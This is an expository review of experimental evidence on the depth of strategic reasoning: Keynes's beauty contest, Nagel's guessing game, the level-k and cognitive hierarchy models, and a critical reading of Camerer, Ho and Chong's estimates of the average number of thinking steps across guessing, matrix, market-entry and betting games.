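# Depth of strategic reasoning in people who cannot coordinate in advance: the experimental evidence

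## Games without prior coordination, and how levels of reasoning are defined

People reason strategically when the result of their own choice depends on what others choose at the same time. For example, a firm deciding whether to enter a new market has to consider what other firms will do, because the market may be worth entering only if few others enter too. What the others do may depend on what they expect the firm to do, which may depend in turn on what they think the firm expects of them. Depth of reasoning is the number of such steps that a person's choice reflects. Since the 1990s, experimental economists have tried to measure it by having people play unfamiliar games for money and inferring the number of steps from their choices. They usually report that most people take one or two steps.

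The idea of levels of reasoning is older than the experiments. In his *General Theory* of 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average reader's. A sensible competitor ignores both his own taste and what he thinks other people find pretty, and tries to work out what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

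### The guessing game and its equilibrium

In economics, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a rule that turns everyone's choices into payoffs. In the best-known laboratory version of Keynes's competition, each member of a group writes down a number from 0 to 100 without seeing anyone else's. The person whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

A best response is the choice that pays a player most, given what that player believes the others will do. Someone who expects an average of 60 should guess about 40. Some guesses make no sense under any belief. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and a guess of 90 can never do better than a guess of 66.7 and will sometimes do worse. Economists call such a choice dominated. (Strictly, 90 is only *weakly* dominated, because there are cases in which 90 and 66.7 both win nothing.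 A strictly dominated choice pays less than some alternative in every case.)

Now suppose that everyone sees this and expects the others to see it too. Then nobody will guess above 66.7, so the target cannot exceed 44.4, and guesses above 44.4 can also be ruled out. A third round of the same argument lowers the highest remaining guess to 29.6, and a fourth lowers it to 19.8. After k rounds it is 100 × (2/3)^k, which approaches zero as k grows, so zero is the only guess that is never ruled out.

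Everyone choosing zero is also the game's equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which each player best-responds to what the others actually do. Nagel (1995) gives a short proof in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. If anybody picks a positive number, two-thirds of the average is below the highest number chosen. The player who chose that number could have improved his chances by going lower, so the choices are not an equilibrium.

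Reaching zero by thought alone requires two things, according to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012): players must choose rationally given their beliefs, and their beliefs about one another must be correct. People who play a game repeatedly can learn correct beliefs by seeing what the others do. In a first encounter they can only reason their way to them, and may get them wrong. A player who reasons all the way to zero when the average turns out to be 35 is far from the target of 23 and loses to someone who thought less.

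### What the laboratory takes away

Outside the laboratory, people playing a game have usually talked beforehand, learned how such games tend to go, or played the same opponents before. Any of these can align their expectations without anyone having to reason about anyone else, so an experimenter who wants to observe that reasoning has to remove them all.

Experimenters can easily prevent communication, as Nagel did by seating her subjects far apart in a large classroom. They can remove precedent by using an unfamiliar game and pairing strangers. Feedback is a subtler problem because, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) point out in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, even unsophisticated learning may lead people to equilibrium in a game they play repeatedly. An observer who sees only their final choices cannot tell whether they got there by learning or by reasoning. Costa-Gomes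 and Crawford therefore gave each subject a series of different games, with a new partner each time and no results between games. A choice made under these conditions is an initial response, and nearly all the evidence on depth of reasoning concerns initial responses.

Experimenters announce the rules publicly, so every subject knows them and knows that the others know them. But the subjects have no outside help in predicting each other. "Cannot coordinate" refers only to this lack of information, and their interests may align or conflict. In the guessing game, for example, they compete for one prize.

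### The level-k model

In the level-k model, a player starts with a simple picture of the others and refines it a limited number of times. In that starting picture, the others are level-0 (L0) players, who pick at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, so the average is 50. An L1 player believes that everyone else is L0 and best-responds by guessing two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. An L2 player believes that everyone else is L1 and guesses two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. An L3 player believes that everyone else is L2 and guesses 14.8. In general, an Lk player guesses 50 × p^k, where p is the fraction in the rules (two-thirds here).

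These figures omit the effect of a player's own number on the average. With sixteen players, the exact L1 answer is 32.6. Nagel considered this correction and saw no indication that her subjects tried to compute it.

Level-k models don't require any actual player to be an L0. Crawford and colleagues describe L0 as L1's model of other people, and as L2's model of L1's model. Researchers usually estimate the number of real L0 players at zero or close to it. The higher types are rational in that each best-responds to a belief, and they go wrong only because that belief is too simple.

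A player's level is therefore a poor measure of reasoning ability. An L1 player may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but see no point because they expect the others to reason less. Crawford and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but say the evidence is not conclusive. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, builds a formal model in which "level k" describes only what a player believes about the others (that they all have lower levels) and there is no limit on how far anyone can reason. She proves that a level-k player still stops after at most k steps, because there is nothing left to work out. Such players make almost exactly the choices that the standard models predict for people who can reason only a few steps, so observed choices alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of player.

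### The cognitive hierarchy model

An L3 player believes that all the other players are L2s. Such a belief is implausible, and becomes more so as k rises. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced it with a belief that the others are a mixture of levels. In their cognitive hierarchy (CH) model, a player who does k steps of thinking believes that the others do between 0 and k − 1 steps. He correctly estimates the relative proportions of players at those lower steps, but wrongly assumes that nobody else thinks as far as he does. Camerer and colleagues defend this feature of the model with psychological evidence that people are persistently overconfident about their skill relative to others.

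The model also needs a distribution of steps in the population. Each extra step puts more strain on working memory, so the share of people at step k, relative to the share at step k − 1, ought to fall as k grows. If that ratio is τ/k, the shares follow a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who do exactly k steps, and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. It is the model's only free parameter. A step-k player's belief about the share of step-h players is then

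g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h below k, and zero otherwise.

Camerer and colleagues suggest τ = 1.5 as a reasonable default. With this value, the formula puts 22.3 percent of players at step 0 and 33.5 percent at step 1. A step-2 player assumes that all the other players are in these two groups, in the same relative proportions, so he expects 40 percent of them to be at step 0 (22.3 / 55.8) and 60 percent at step 1. He therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The same procedure gives the guesses at higher steps.

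| Steps of thinking | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Guess in the CH model | Guess in the level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 or more | 2% | 22.5 or a little less | 6.6 or less |

Weighting the CH guesses by the shares gives a predicted average of about 33.5. Camerer and colleagues report that group averages in this game typically fall between 20 and 35, so the prediction is near the top of the usual range and far from zero.

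With an average of 33.5, the winning number is 22.3. In the last two columns of the table, the CH guesses approach 22.3 and stay close to it as the number of steps rises, because a player who does many steps has nearly accurate beliefs about the other players. The level-k guesses keep falling, so an L5 player in that group guesses 6.6 and loses to any L2 player. Camerer and colleagues prefer the CH model partly because more thinking makes a player's beliefs more accurate, whereas in the level-k model it makes them less accurate. However, the CH model is less closely tied to the logic of dominance. An Lk player's guess always survives k rounds of deletion in this game, but the CH player at step 4 guesses 22.8, and four rounds of deletion remove every guess above 19.8.

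The table also shows how much the share of players at steps 1 and 2 depends on whether step 0 players are counted. At τ = 1.5, steps 1 and 2 make up 59 percent of all players but 75 percent of those who do any strategic thinking. The Poisson formula always puts some real people at step 0. An analyst who assumes that L0 players exist only in the minds of L1 players will naturally report a share closer to 75 percent.

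When the game has only two players, both models predict that everyone who does even one step of thinking will choose zero. Two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so zero can never lose to a higher one. If one player says 20 and the other 60, for example, the average is 40, the target is 26.7, and 20 wins. At τ = 1.5, 78 percent of players should choose zero. Camerer and colleagues report that people choose zero more often in pairs than in groups of three, both in earlier experiments by Brit Grosskopf and Nagel and in new ones of their own, but not nearly as often as the model predicts. It seems that a fair number of people take two-thirds of some plausible average without checking which guess would win, which in a large group makes them look exactly like L1 players.

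### First evidence

Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game with 15 to 18 subjects in each, and nobody took part in more than one. The target fraction p was one-half in three sessions, two-thirds in four and four-thirds in three. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about 13 dollars) per round. After every round the experimenter wrote all the guesses on the blackboard, along with the average and the target, so only the first round counts as an initial response.

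In that first round, nobody in the one-half and two-thirds sessions chose zero, and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. The average guess was 27.1 when the target was half the average and 36.7 when it was two-thirds. Few subjects made dominated guesses. In the two-thirds sessions, 10 percent guessed above 67, and in the one-half sessions, 6 percent guessed above 50, the highest possible target. Most people had therefore understood the game but still guessed far above the equilibrium of zero.

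The guesses clustered around values that shifted with p as 50 × p^k does. For p = 2/3, Nagel defined intervals around the predicted values (30 to 37 for the first step, 20 to 25 for the second) and compared the number of guesses inside such intervals with the number in the gaps. In the one-half and two-thirds sessions, almost 50 percent of the guesses lay near step 1 or step 2, with few in the gap between them, and only 6 to 10 percent lay at step 3 or beyond. The clustering was statistically significant for all three values of p.

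In Nagel's own count, almost 50 percent of guesses fit one or two steps of reasoning, although people often cite this experiment for the claim that most people reason this way. The remaining guesses include some above 50, some near 50 and some between the clusters.

The gap between step 1 and step 2 is a particular problem for the CH model. At τ = 1.5, the model predicts that a quarter of the players will guess 26.7, which is inside the gap. τ would have to be 3 to lower the step-2 guess to 25, the edge of Nagel's interval, and almost all estimates of the average number of steps from such data are below three. The CH model may well predict a group's average guess correctly but still get the individual guesses wrong.

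Two models of equilibrium play with mistakes both fail to produce several separate bunches of guesses that shift when p changes. The simpler model adds random error to a guess of zero. The more refined one, quantal response equilibrium, assumes that players choose better options more often than worse ones and hold correct beliefs about how noisily the others choose. Costa-Gomes and Crawford compare the bunches to the lines in a spectrograph that hinted at the chemical elements before anyone had isolated them. The comparison is generous, since the pattern covers about half the guesses, but the argument against smooth error is sound.

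Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998), in *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, had subjects play in groups of three or seven, with p at 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.3. Some subjects chose between 100 and 200 instead of between 0 and 100, which shortens the reasoning needed to reach equilibrium. With p = 1.3, the first round of deleting dominated guesses rules out everything below 130, the second everything below 169, and the third everything below 200, which is the equilibrium. The two-thirds game from 0 to 100 needs infinitely many rounds. Even so, Costa-Gomes and Crawford report that initial guesses in these games were rarely equilibrium guesses, and that most respected between zero and three rounds of deletion. They caution that in a group of three, a player's first guess can noticeably influence what the other two do later, so it is not quite a clean initial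 response.

Students in a classroom are a narrow sample, but guesses also clustered near 33 and 22 in contests that Antoni Bosch-Domènech and co-workers ran through the *Financial Times*, *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and *Expansión*. More than 7,500 volunteers submitted one guess each. Crawford and colleagues include these contests in their survey.

When the same group plays repeatedly, the guesses fall, and after enough rounds the average comes close to zero. Nagel tested whether people were learning to think more deeply by measuring each later guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50. On that scale the most common depth was two steps in both the first round and the fourth. Guesses can keep falling at a constant depth because the starting point falls each round. If the last round's average was 36.7, two steps down from there is 16.3, and the next round starts lower again.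 Nagel thought even this gave her subjects too much credit, and preferred the explanation that people simply adjust in whichever direction would have served them better last time. Under either explanation, a group's arrival at zero after several rounds is not evidence that anyone in it reasoned to zero.

### The early estimates of types

While Nagel was studying one game with a hundred possible answers, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson were studying many games in which two players each pick one of three options and face the same table of payoffs. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), they made some of the first estimates of how many people belong to each type, and found large numbers of L1 and L2 players alongside some who played equilibrium. In *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), they widened the theory to five boundedly rational types, which differ in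 what they believe about other players and how reliably they choose the best response to those beliefs.

The two papers disagree about L2. The second included a type called Worldly, which best-responds to a mix of error-prone L1 players and equilibrium players. According to Costa-Gomes and Crawford, once Worldly was included, the data from a closely related experiment almost completely rejected L2, and people whom the first analysis would have classified as L2 fitted Worldly better. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect, based on their own later tests, that the rejection was a mistake. Still, the disagreement shows that the number of "level-2 players" in an experiment depends partly on which other types the analyst includes. Having only three options per game makes this worse, because quite different rules often pick the same option and someone choosing at random matches any given rule a third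 of the time.

### One guess, several rules

Nagel's design avoids that problem because lucky matches are unlikely with a hundred possible numbers, but its data cannot distinguish Lk players from players who reason by dominance, as game theorists do. A D1 player deletes the dominated choices once, treats everything that remains as equally likely and best-responds to that. In the two-thirds game, this player deletes all numbers above 66.7, expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, the same as an L2 player. A D2 player deletes twice, is left with the numbers up to 44.4, expects 22.2 and guesses 14.8, the same as an L3 player. The Lk and D(k−1) guesses are identical for any p below one: after k − 1 rounds of deletion, the midpoint of what remains is 50 × p^(k−1), and p times that is 50 × p^k, the Lk guess.

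The D1 player assumed only that other people would not do anything foolish, while the L2 player assumed specifically that they would guess 33. In other games, these two ways of reasoning can lead to quite different answers. Costa-Gomes and Crawford remark that readers have often taken the bunches of guesses in Nagel's data as proof that people delete dominated choices step by step, but her two-thirds sessions cannot show whether they do.

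Her four-thirds sessions come closer. When p is above one, Nagel notes, no number from 0 to 100 is dominated. A D1 player then has nothing to delete and guesses 66.7, while an L2 player guesses 88.9. But each of her subjects played at a single value of p, so we don't know what someone who guessed 67 at four-thirds would have guessed at two-thirds. That person may have been an L1, a D1 or a D2.

A guess of 22 in the two-thirds game has even more possible explanations. It could come from an L2, a D1, or someone at step 5 of the CH model, who guesses 22.5. It could also come from a player who uses no simplified model, predicts the other guesses correctly, and aims at the number that will win, which is 22.3 at τ = 1.5. That player is as strategically sophisticated as a player can be, but an analyst would score them at level 2 from one guess. To tell these players apart, an experimenter needs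 many choices from each of them, in games where these decision rules lead to different numbers. Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed their experiment to do this and gave every subject sixteen games.

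## Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004): one number for depth of reasoning across many games

The CH model does little more than redescribe the data if researchers have to reset τ, its one adjustable number, for every new game, but a single value that works in very different games probably reflects something about the players. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in several classes of game and usually found values between 1 and 2, so they recommend 1.5 as a default. People often cite this result as evidence that most people reason one or two steps, but that claim is different and harder to support.

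### Why a Poisson distribution, and how τ is estimated

Camerer and colleagues also estimated the share of players at each step separately, without assuming a Poisson distribution, and found substantial numbers of players at steps 0, 1 and 2. But this approach needs about seven free parameters, while the Poisson distribution needs only one. In four of the five data sets they examined, the Poisson version did less than 1 percent worse on their measure of fit. The idea behind the formula, that working memory limits the number of steps, also has a little direct support. Giovanna Devetag and Massimo Warglien found that people who can repeat longer strings of digits are modestly more likely to eliminate dominated choices step by step.

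Under the Poisson form, assumptions about the shares also constrain τ. If step 1 is more common than either step 0 or step 2, τ must lie between 1 and 2. If steps 0 and 2 are equally common, τ is √2, or 1.41. If steps 0 and 1 together are twice as common as step 2, τ is the golden ratio, 1.618. Camerer and colleagues admit that none of these assumptions is more compelling than the others, so only data can justify an exact value.

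For guessing games, they chose the τ that brought the model's predicted average closest to the group's actual average. For all other games, they estimated τ by maximum likelihood. Given a value of τ, the model assigns a probability to every option in a game. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices subjects made gives the likelihood of the data, and the best estimate is the τ that makes this product largest. (Researchers report the logarithm of the likelihood, which is negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.) If the model gives a probability of zero to any choice that a subject made, the whole product is zero. The model includes step-0 players partly for psychological reasons and partly to prevent this, since they choose every option some of the time.

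### Twenty-four guessing games

Camerer and colleagues collected 24 samples of first-round play in guessing games, some from earlier papers and some new. The table lists ten of them, all from games where the equilibrium guess was zero.

| Sample | Subjects | Average guess | τ | 90 percent interval for τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
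| German students (Nagel) | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.5 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 4.7 |

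The ordering makes sense, with higher estimates for people with mathematical training and people who chose to enter a newspaper contest. The estimates for chief executives, German students and healthy 80-year-olds are nearly the same.

Across all 24 samples, the median τ is 1.30 and the mean is 1.61. The paper's introduction and the labels at the foot of its table give 1.61 as the median, but the main text correctly gives it as the mean, as the 24 printed values confirm. The mistake matters because 1.61 appears elsewhere as the value for a typical sample, although the median is much lower.

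The spread of the 24 estimates matters more. Eight are below 1, eight are between 1 and 2, and eight are above 2. Camerer and colleagues point out that about half of the confidence intervals include 1.5, but some of those intervals are so wide that they include almost any value.

Some of the variation in τ comes from the games rather than the players. When the target was 1.1 or 1.3 times the average and guesses could range from 100 to 200, the average guess was about 150, the middle of the range, and the estimates of τ were 0.1 and 0. Camerer and colleagues think these subjects had trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers. In four other samples, the equilibrium was 72, inside the range of possible guesses, and τ ranged from 2.0 to 4.9. Each extra step of reasoning moves the guess only slightly in such a game, so it takes many steps to explain a small movement towards 72.

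Caltech students show the same thing more clearly. They averaged 21.7 when they played in pairs, 21.5 in groups of three and 23.0 in larger groups. These averages are close, but the corresponding values of τ are 0.8, 1.8 and 3.0. The model predicts that everyone who thinks at least one step chooses zero in pairs, so it can only produce an average of 22 if over 40 percent of the players choose at random. In larger groups, a similar average requires players to think three steps on average. It is hard to believe that Caltech students thought so much less in pairs. More likely, the model is wrong about how people approach the two-person game, and this error distorts the estimate of τ.

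Camerer and colleagues also compared stakes of $1 and $4 per person per round in the game with equilibrium 72. Their table gives τ as 2.00 for low stakes and 4.90 for high stakes, while their text gives 2.51 and 5.01. With either pair, τ roughly doubles when the stakes rise. However, only 14 subjects played for high stakes, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.7 to 3.8 for low stakes and 3.4 to 4.9 for high stakes). The table also lists 17 men and 46 women in this game as separate samples. They total 63, as do the 49 low-stakes and 14 high-stakes subjects, so the four samples are probably the same 63 people divided in two ways.

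Each τ is chosen to match an average, so a good match to the average is no evidence for the model. A better check is whether the same τ also predicts the spread of guesses and the most common guess. Across samples, the predicted and actual standard deviations correlate at a respectable 0.72. But the game theorists' most common guess was 0 and their standard deviation was 21.8, while the model predicts 16 and 9.2. Newspaper readers most often guessed 1, while the model predicts 24. In both groups, some people guessed at or near the equilibrium and others guessed far above it. The groups may therefore have contained few people who think three or four steps, even though their averages suggest that depth of reasoning.

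### Sixty more estimates

Camerer and colleagues also used five data sets from other kinds of games, since a theory of guessing games alone would not be very useful. Three consist of matrix games, in which each player picks one of two to four options and a table shows the payoffs: 12 games from Stahl and Wilson's 1995 paper, eight from David Cooper and John Van Huyck, and 13 from Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta. The fourth has 22 games with mixed equilibria, in which equilibrium players choose at random in particular proportions so that nobody can exploit them. The fifth is a market entry game at five levels of demand. Subjects played without feedback. In the last two sets, they were a total of 48 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College.

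Camerer and colleagues report 60 game-by-game estimates with a median of 1.55, the middle half falling between 0.98 and 2.21. Their table prints only 59, because one entry game has no estimate, and the median of those is 1.67. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, their longer working paper, covers 80 samples and has a median of 1.65. The median is therefore fairly stable, but estimates for individual games vary more. Of the 59 printed estimates, 23 lie between 1 and 2, three are exactly zero, and five are above 5, with the highest at 15.9.

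When τ is held constant across all the games in a data set, the estimates are 1.54 for Stahl and Wilson, 1.73 for Costa-Gomes and co-workers, 1.48 for the mixed-equilibrium games, 0.82 for Cooper and Van Huyck, and 0.73 for market entry. A default of 1.5 is close to the first three estimates and about twice the last two.

The estimate of 1.54 for Stahl and Wilson depends on leaving out three of their 12 games. In those three, many subjects chose the equilibrium option, but no number of thinking steps leads to it. In the model, only step-0 players ever pick it, and they do so a third of the time. At τ = 1.5 that gives the option a probability of about 7 percent, so the model fits very badly when many people choose it. It fits these three games best when everybody is step 0, and including them outweighs the other nine and drops the common estimate to zero. Camerer and colleagues report this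 in a footnote and suggest letting some step-0 players choose the equilibrium option. It is still a failure of the model, and it occurs in games where equilibrium theory does comparatively well.

The estimates also depend on how the model treats mistakes. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted the same three sets of matrix games with a version in which players choose better options more often but not always. The common τ became 8.44 for Stahl and Wilson, 0.81 for Cooper and Van Huyck and 2.22 for Costa-Gomes and co-workers. The Cooper and Van Huyck figure barely changed, but the Stahl and Wilson figure rose more than fivefold from 1.54, so 1.54 steps is not a reliable measurement of their subjects' reasoning.

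### A typical matrix game

Camerer and colleagues illustrated the model with two games in which its advantage over equilibrium was the median for the data set, to avoid selecting unusually favourable examples. The first comes from Costa-Gomes and co-workers. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | L | R | Actual share | CH prediction |
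|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 45, 66 | 82, 31 | 92% | 82% |
| TM | 22, 14 | 57, 55 | 0% | 6% |
| BM | 30, 42 | 28, 37 | 0% | 6% |
| B | 15, 60 | 61, 88 | 8% | 6% |
| Actual share | 64% | 36% | | |
| CH prediction | 55% | 45% | | |

T pays the row player more than any other row, whatever the column player does. A column player who sees this expects T, against which L pays 66 and R only 31. Equilibrium theory therefore predicts T and L every time. Nearly all row players chose T, but over a third of column players chose R.

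The CH model explains this with step-1 players. A step-1 column player treats all four rows as equally likely, so she chooses R, which has an average payoff of 52.75, over L, which has 45.5. A step-2 column player knows that step-1 row players choose T, and switches to L. The predicted share of R is therefore the share of step-1 players plus half the share of step-0 players. Row players don't need this reasoning because T is best whatever the column player does, so all of them choose it except some at step 0.

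Camerer and colleagues write that these predictions use the data set's common τ of 1.73, but the printed numbers correspond to a τ of about 1.5. At 1.73 the model would predict 87 percent for T and 40 percent for R, which is closer to what the subjects did.

The result is less clear-cut in their second example, a mixed-equilibrium game. The CH model's predictions are closer than equilibrium to actual play in both roles, but still far off for row players. Column players chose one option 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in equilibrium and 84 percent in the CH model. Only 28 percent of row players chose an option that never pays more than zero, while equilibrium predicts 67 percent and the CH model 50 percent.

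### How much better than equilibrium?

The CH model has a much higher likelihood than equilibrium, but the size of the gap depends partly on how choices that equilibrium rules out are scored. With a common τ, the CH model's log-likelihood for the Cooper and Van Huyck games is −868, against −5,422 for equilibrium. Most of these games have equilibria that assign a probability of one to a single option and zero to the rest. A single off-equilibrium choice would make the likelihood of equilibrium zero, so Camerer and colleagues gave such choices a probability of 0.0001. Each one subtracts 9.2 from equilibrium's log-likelihood, while a choice that only step-0 players make in a three-option game subtracts about 2.6 from the CH model's.

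The figure of 0.0001 is arbitrary. With 0.01, each off-equilibrium choice would subtract 4.6 from the log-likelihood, and equilibrium's deficit in the matrix games would shrink by roughly half. The CH model would still be ahead, but the gap is large mostly because equilibrium, unlike the CH model, leaves almost no room for mistakes. Crawford and colleagues use a fairer comparison, "equilibrium plus noise", which includes an estimated error rate.

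Mean squared deviation avoids this problem because no single surprising choice can dominate it. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share for each option. The table gives its square root, in percentage points, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

| Data set | CH, τ from the same data | CH, τ from the other four sets | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 18 | 20 | 30 |
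| Cooper and Van Huyck | 12 | 18 | 45 |
| Costa-Gomes and co-workers | 10 | 15 | 37 |
| Mixed equilibria | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Market entry | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The CH model is clearly better in the matrix games and somewhat better in the mixed ones. The middle column is the most informative because it shows the model's predictions for games that were not used to set τ. Camerer and colleagues describe these predictions as only a little less accurate, which is fair if accuracy is measured by likelihood. Measured by squared deviation, the errors grow by half for the games of Cooper and Van Huyck and of Costa-Gomes and co-workers. The CH model loses its entire advantage in the market entry game.

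### The market entry game

This last result is awkward, because the market entry game is one of the model's best-known successes. In the laboratory version, 12 players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that can support 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them. Each entrant earns $1 if no more than that number enter, and nothing if more do. Anyone who stays out earns 50 cents. The players cannot talk, and nothing distinguishes those who should enter from those who should not. Yet in earlier experiments the number of entrants closely followed the size of the market, even in the first round. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of his own pilot results that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic."

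Camerer and colleagues offer an explanation in which nobody has to reason very far. Suppose there are very many players, and let d be demand, the share of them that the market can support. A player should enter if the share of others entering is below d.

- Step-0 players enter half the time, whatever d is.
- Step-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they enter if d is above 0.5 and stay out if it is below.
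- Step-2 players think that a share 1/(1 + τ) of the others are at step 0 and the rest are at step 1. When d is below 0.5, they expect the step-1 players to stay out and total entry to be 0.5/(1 + τ). When d is above 0.5, they expect the step-1 players to enter and total entry to be (0.5 + τ)/(1 + τ).

At τ = 1.5 these two expected totals are 0.2 and 0.8. A step-2 player therefore enters when d is between 0.2 and 0.5, where too few step-1 players enter, and stays out when d is between 0.5 and 0.8, where too many do. Step-3 players correct the smaller errors that remain, and so on. Each group acts as if it could see the decisions of the groups below it, so the simultaneous game ends much as it would if people had entered one after another until the market was full.

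Carrying the calculation through all the steps at τ = 1.5 gives the following.

| Demand | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted entry | 11% | 36% | 41% | 59% | 64% | 89% |

In the model, as in experiments, entry follows demand closely but is too high in small markets and too low in large ones. Step-0 players cause these departures in the model. Half of them, or 11 percent of the whole population, enter even when there is hardly any demand, and the other half stay out even when there is room for nearly everybody.

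Whether total entry always rises with demand depends on what happens around d = 0.5, where all the step-1 players switch from staying out to entering. Players at higher steps tend to enter just below 0.5, to fill the space that step-1 players leave, and to stay out just above it, because they expect a crowd. If these higher-step players outnumber the step-1 players, they can more than cancel the step-1 switch, and total entry may fall as demand rises. They do not outnumber the step-1 players as long as 1 + 2τ is at least e^τ, which holds for τ up to about 1.25.

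The recommended value of 1.5 violates this condition, but the consequence is minor. Predicted entry drops only from 50.2 percent just below d = 0.5 to 49.8 percent just above it, and Camerer and colleagues also say that the effect is probably small. The estimate for their own entry data, 0.73, easily satisfies the condition. But at 0.73 the model explains this apparently well-coordinated behaviour by assuming that nearly half of the players are at step 0, where they enter or stay out at random with equal probability.

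The level-k model does worse here. An L2 player expects everyone to behave like L1, so he enters whenever d is below 0.5 and stays out whenever it is above. L3 players do the reverse. Whatever the mixture of levels, total entry can depend only on whether d is above or below 0.5, but in experiments entry rises smoothly with d. *Cognitive Hierarchy* (Chong, Camerer and Ho, 2005) gives a second example, a lopsided version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for a particular match can be any amount above 1. When this prize is larger, players in that role more often choose the option that can win it. The CH model predicts this, but the level-k model makes the same prediction for every prize.

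### Betting and pricing with τ fixed at 1.5

Camerer and colleagues also used τ = 1.5 to predict two experiments without fitting it to them. One was a betting game in which two players have different information about which of four states has occurred. If both are rational, both know this, and so on, they should never both agree to bet, because a player can infer from the other's willingness to bet that he himself would lose. But in an experiment by Ylva Sovik most players did bet. The CH model also predicts a lot of betting, because step-1 players ignore what they could infer from the other player's willingness to bet. It is much less accurate about when people bet. It predicts that the first player will bet 46 percent of the time with one piece of information and 89 percent with the other, but the actual rates were 77 and 53 percent, so the model is wrong about which information leads to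 more betting.

The other experiment, by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, was about money illusion, the failure to adjust for inflation. Groups of four set prices between 1 and 30. The equilibrium prices are 11 for half of the players and 14 for the others. When players gained from pricing high while others priced low, the median prices were 11 and 14. When players gained from matching each other's prices, the medians were 21 and 22.5. If all players fall for money illusion and τ is 1.5, the CH model predicts 11 and 14 in the first case and 21 and 26 in the second. To get these predictions, Camerer and colleagues had to change slightly what step-1 players believe about the group average.

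However, 1.5 is a compromise in this experiment, where the best-fitting τ is 2.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Fehr and Tyran note that misjudging the others reduces earnings much more in the first case, so people may have thought harder when they had more to lose. This would also fit the high-stakes guessing game. Camerer and colleagues think a later theory should derive the number of steps from the benefits of thinking and the effort it takes. Chong, Camerer and Ho compare τ to aversion to risk, which nobody expects to be the same for every person and situation.

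Practice may also matter. In work still in progress at publication, Camerer and colleagues found that the average number of steps rose by about 0.7 between the first and second halves of the 22 mixed-equilibrium games. Subjects received no feedback in these games, so they can't have learned from results.

### What a forecast is worth

A theory can fit the data better than its rival and still be useless as advice, so Camerer and colleagues calculated what a player would earn by following each theory. Suppose a player uses the CH model to forecast the others' choices and best-responds to the forecast. The model's economic value is the difference between what this player would earn against the real subjects and what the subjects earned on average. No forecast could add more than a player would gain by knowing in advance how often the others choose each option. The CH forecasts again used a τ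 estimated from the other four data sets.

| Data set | Subjects' earnings | Using equilibrium | Using CH | Knowing the others' choices | Share of possible gain, equilibrium | Share of possible gain, CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 195 | 200 | 208 | 243 | 10% | 26% |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 586 | 616 | 641 | 664 | 39% | 71% |
| Costa-Gomes and co-workers | 264 | 279 | 286 | 306 | 35% | 52% |
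| Mixed equilibria | 328 | 311 | 460 | 708 | −4% | 35% |
| Market entry | 118 | 120 | 128 | 176 | 3% | 17% |

The CH model captures 17 to 71 percent of the possible gain, and equilibrium captures −4 to 39 percent. (Camerer and colleagues round the CH range to "20 to 70 percent" in their text, but their conclusion gives it as 10 to 50 percent, which does not match the table.) If the subjects had been in equilibrium, best-responding to the equilibrium forecast would have gained nothing, and best-responding to a wrong forecast such as the CH model's would have tended to lose money. The positive values are therefore evidence, independent of likelihoods, that the subjects were not in equilibrium.

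The CH forecast uses data from other games that the subjects never saw, which could be seen as an unfair advantage. Camerer and colleagues reply that the subjects had their own knowledge of how people like themselves tend to behave. This seems reasonable, since forecasters normally sell this kind of distilled data.

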